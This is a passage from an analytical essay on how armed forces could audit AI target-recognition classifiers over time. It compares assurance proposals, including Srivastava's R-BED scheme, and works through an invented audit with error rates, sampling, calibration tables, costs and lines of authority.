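The study excludes what it calls classical machine learning, which presumably covers most of the classifiers that armed forces use to recognise targets. Much of its reasoning still applies to them. The team distinguishes between a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. General Simpson's test lacked the argument, a reason to believe that images taken at an oblique angle resembled the view from overhead.

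Expiry conditions also suit classifiers, although the evidence for them goes out of date because the surroundings change, not the system. The team also recommends approving a system only for a stated role and set of conditions, an idea it takes partly from self-driving cars. This should be easier for a classifier than for an agent that helps run a headquarters, because a force can specify the sensor, altitude, terrain and season, though not camouflage that an enemy has yet to invent.

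Other parts don't transfer, such as the proposal to keep a frozen copy of an agent as approved, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its behaviour with the fielded agent's. An unchanged classifier would give the same output as its frozen copy on every image, so the comparison becomes useful only after retraining, as with successive versions of a drone model.

### R-BED's four kinds of check

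*R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) offers a more detailed scheme for connecting test results to permission to operate. It is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its only worked example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. The paper separates four activities that people tend to group together as continuous assurance. The last column of the table applies them to a target classifier.

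| Activity | When it happens | What it establishes | Example for a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or permission reaches its end date | Whether both are still current | Staff look up when anyone last tested the model over snow |
| Monitoring | Continuously to monthly | Whether a signal has crossed a preset limit | Alarms per hour have doubled |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards still work when something fails | Testers hide known vehicles under nets |
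| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, incident or near miss | Whether particular evidence still holds | The unit receives a new camera |

Srivastava proposes a register that lists each piece of evidence with its date, owner, expiry and the components it depends on. A change to a component affects only the evidence that depends on that component. If the dependence is critical, a small patch requires a person to review the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a major change invalidates the evidence. Under this proposal, permission to operate lasts no longer than the evidence supporting it.

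A classifier's accuracy figure might depend critically on the model and the camera but hardly at all on the map software, in which case a new camera would invalidate the figure but a new map display would not. Srivastava names only parts of the system, such as models, tools and data. A force would also have to list terrain, season and known enemy countermeasures, or the register would not change when the system moved from farmland into a town.

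Under his strict rule for passing a test, the organisation sets the highest tolerable error rate in advance, and the system passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is no higher than that limit. Suppose the limit is 15%. A system that gets 9 of 86 cases wrong has an error rate of about 10%, but the interval reaches 19%, so it fails. With 40 errors in 400 cases, the interval ends at about 13% and the system passes. The rule gives a programme a reason to pay for a larger sample, because a small one widens the interval and makes a pass less likely.

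Srivastava labels the register, the monitoring schedule and the assurance levels for safeguards as proposals, and states that no component has been empirically validated. He lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that independent testers find faults that teams miss when they assess themselves, and that teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. His default periods, including a maximum of 90 days for permission in the most serious cases, are illustrations that he didn't derive from data.

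### An audit of one fielded classifier

Suppose a classifier marks 200 vehicles a day in drone video, and its approval lasts 90 days. At the last audit, 90% of its detections were correct. These figures and the audit results below are invented.

If the share of correct detections falls to 80%, the classifier makes 20 more errors a day. A fault that begins at a random time will run for 45 days on average before the next audit, so the expected number of extra errors is

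$$200 \times (0.90 - 0.80) \times \frac{90}{2} = 900.$$

| Time between audits | Average extra errors before the next audit | Most extra errors | Cases to verify per year, at 200 per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 70 | 140 | 10,400 |
| 30 days | 300 | 600 | About 2,400 |
| 90 days | 900 | 1,800 | About 800 |
| One year | 3,650 | 7,300 | 200 |

If checking the sample took two weeks, another 280 errors would accumulate. Monitoring can lower the total. If an unusual signal led to an early check within ten days in half of all cases, the average for quarterly audits would fall from 900 errors to about 550. Faults that produce no signal would still continue until the next audit.

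The auditors have a computer pick 200 detections at random from the 2,800 made in the last two weeks, counting each parked vehicle once. A sample from the whole quarter would mix detections from before and after the fault. If the fault began halfway through the quarter, the error rate would average 15%, and the audit would have only about an even chance of reaching the limit described below.

Two analysts label each object separately, without seeing the model's label or confidence score, and a third settles disagreements. Analysts make mistakes too, so they need more evidence than the original image. A later pass by another sensor or a patrol's report might help.

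The analysts won't be able to identify every object. If they can't identify 30 of the 200, and the model was right on 153 of the other 170, it made between 17 and 47 errors. The auditors shouldn't leave out the 30 without saying so, because the hardest objects to identify may be those the model gets wrong most often. Under Srivastava's rules, a result this uncertain would count as unresolved, which he distinguishes from safe.

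The auditors also have to search images in which the classifier marked nothing, to estimate how many vehicles it missed. Suppose the two weeks of video contain 50,000 unmarked patches of ground, each small enough to hold one vehicle at most. Analysts search 1,000 of them at random and find six missed vehicles, which suggests about 300 in all. If 2,240 of the 2,800 detections were right, the classifier found about 88% of the vehicles. Because this estimate is based on only six misses, the true figure could be anywhere from 77% to 95%.

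Even that range is probably too favourable, because analysts will also miss some of the vehicles that nets hid from the classifier. The auditors can reduce this problem by parking their own vehicles under nets in the same area and counting how many the classifier finds.

**The confidence scores.** Suppose the analysts manage to identify all 200 sampled detections. The auditors group them by score.

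| Confidence band | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 150 | 0.95 | 123 | 82% | 75–87% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 65% | 43–82% |
| All | 200 | 0.89 | 160 | 80% | 74–85% |

The scores in the top band are clearly too high. An officer who acts only on detections scored above 0.9 expects one in twenty to be wrong, but nearly one in five is. The lower bands contain too few cases to show whether their scores are accurate. If those scores matter to the unit, the auditors should sample more cases from those bands.

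Before drawing the sample, the auditors and the unit's headquarters agree to restrict the classifier if 30 or more of the 200 detections are wrong. A classifier that is still right 90% of the time would reach that limit by chance in under 2% of audits, and one that had fallen to 80% would stay below it in about 3%. The classifier in this audit made 40 errors, so it fails.

Raising the minimum score to 0.9 would be a weak restriction, because 27 of the 40 errors in the calibration table are above it. Letting only one brigade use the classifier would reduce the number of errors but not the error rate. Srivastava similarly notes that restricting his refund agent to 5% of customers' requests limits the scale of a failure without preventing it. A better restriction would be to require a second source, such as radar, before anyone treats a detection as a target.

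An officer outside the programme should be able to impose the restriction without the manager's consent. The approval should also lapse automatically if the audit is late. The map software could then hide the model's detections until a named officer signs an extension, to stop commanders from ignoring the lapse as they reportedly ignored the flagged records before the Minab strike. The signature would record who had accepted the risk, though it wouldn't make the model more accurate.

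### Who pays, who checks and who decides

The proposals differ most in how much they settle about money and authority.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who is independent | Where ground truth comes from | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | The Air Force, with dedicated funds | A senior official who reports to the secretary | Mainly left open; instruments log performance | The official can change procedures |
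| Defense Science Board | Mainly the Pentagon's acquisition offices | Existing test organisations | Training and operations | Developers improve the system |
| Richard and colleagues | Left open | An authority usually outside the test organisation decides on fielding | Indirect comparisons where the truth is unknown | Evidence expires, and a named owner answers for what remains uncertain |
| Srivastava | The organisation that adopts the scheme | For serious harms, testers outside the building team and a separate approver | Staged failures and records of outcomes | Restrict, escalate, repair or stop |
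| The audit above | The service, from a separate fund | A test unit outside the programme | Other sensors, patrols and planted vehicles | The test unit's commander restricts use |

The official proposed by the National Academies would have the strongest authority over Air Force testing, and an audit scheme needs someone at that level to protect its budget from cuts like those to the F-35's flight tests. But the post could be eliminated if the secretary stopped supporting it, and even DOT&E, an office established by law, has lost most of its staff to cuts.

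In a training exercise, the army knows where its own vehicles are, so every flight over the exercise area can produce images with known answers for the Board's repository. The Board's report doesn't develop this advantage. Enemy vehicles look different and hide differently, but these images would at least make it possible to test whether a classifier still works in a new season or with a new sensor. As proposed, the repository is mainly for improving systems. It would do more for accountability if somebody also had to report to the units that use a system whether it passed or failed.

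Srivastava's scheme is the most specific about what happens after a failure. It is less helpful on ground truth for an army, because his tester can stage a forbidden refund and see at once whether the payment goes through, while an army can stage the appearance of its own vehicles but not the enemy's behaviour. Richard and colleagues recognise that ground truth may be unavailable in the field, and the comparisons they suggest give only indirect evidence.

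### Cost and delay

If two analysts each spent two hours on each of the 200 detections, an audit would take 800 hours. Auditing one model four times a year would occupy about two analysts full time. Auditing two dozen models, roughly the number that went into use for Ukraine, would take nearly fifty analysts, and more if each model worked in several kinds of terrain. That is still a small staff for a program of Maven's size, though qualified analysts are scarce.

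The audit could take less of analysts' time. The sample of 86 from the earlier calculation would still catch most drops to 80%, and a second analyst could label only a quarter of the cases. Using another AI model to label the images would save more time but could undermine the audit, because models that share training data may make the same mistakes. Richard and colleagues consider AI judges of agents' work better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. An audit could likewise use a second model to decide which patches of ground analysts should search first.

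When there isn't enough money for every check, Srivastava would fund those that concern the most serious harms first and reserve part of the budget for random audits. Staff would report the remaining checks as unfunded, so that nobody could hide the backlog by lowering a system's priority.

Delay is a more serious objection for updates. If every retrained model needed a new approval, units might wait weeks for an urgent correction. Medical regulators have faced the same problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on change plans for medical devices that use AI. Under such a plan, the regulator approves a limited range of changes in advance. A force could likewise allow retraining on new images of the same vehicle types, provided the new model passed a short comparison with the old one. A new camera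 or a new type of target would fall outside the plan.

Approvals will sometimes expire in the middle of an offensive, when a commander may be right to keep using a classifier that is probably sound. Srivastava allows exceptions, but each needs a reason, an approver and its own expiry date. He also insists that an exception doesn't change the status of the evidence. For a classifier, the screen should therefore still show that its accuracy figure is out of date.

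### Secrecy and paperwork

Detailed audit results should remain classified, but the Pentagon could still publish how many models are in use, how many have a current approval and how many failed their last audit, without naming the models or conditions. Legislators would then know whether the audits were taking place. Secrecy also limits who can carry out an independent audit. Srivastava's highest level of independence is an outside party with no commercial stake in the result, but few outsiders could get access to the images, so a test unit with its own chain of command is more realistic.

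The hardest objection to answer is that audits turn into form-filling, a risk that NGA's accreditation scheme already faces. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy all his rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. There is also little research to draw on. Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents and found only 14 that dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time.

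A service can also test its auditors by adding images of vehicles it has already identified to the analysts' queue and counting how many they get right. Srivastava similarly suggests planting errors to test people who approve an AI system's actions, and treats very quick approval of nearly everything as a sign of rubber-stamping.

An unusually low failure rate is another possible sign of cheating. Suppose a service audits 24 models four times a year with the limit of 30 errors in 200. Even if every model stayed exactly 90% accurate, one or two audits a year would fail by chance, and the probability of no failures in three years would be less than 1%. A clean record would therefore justify sending a different team to label some of the same images again, though it wouldn't prove cheating, because more accurate models would fail less often.
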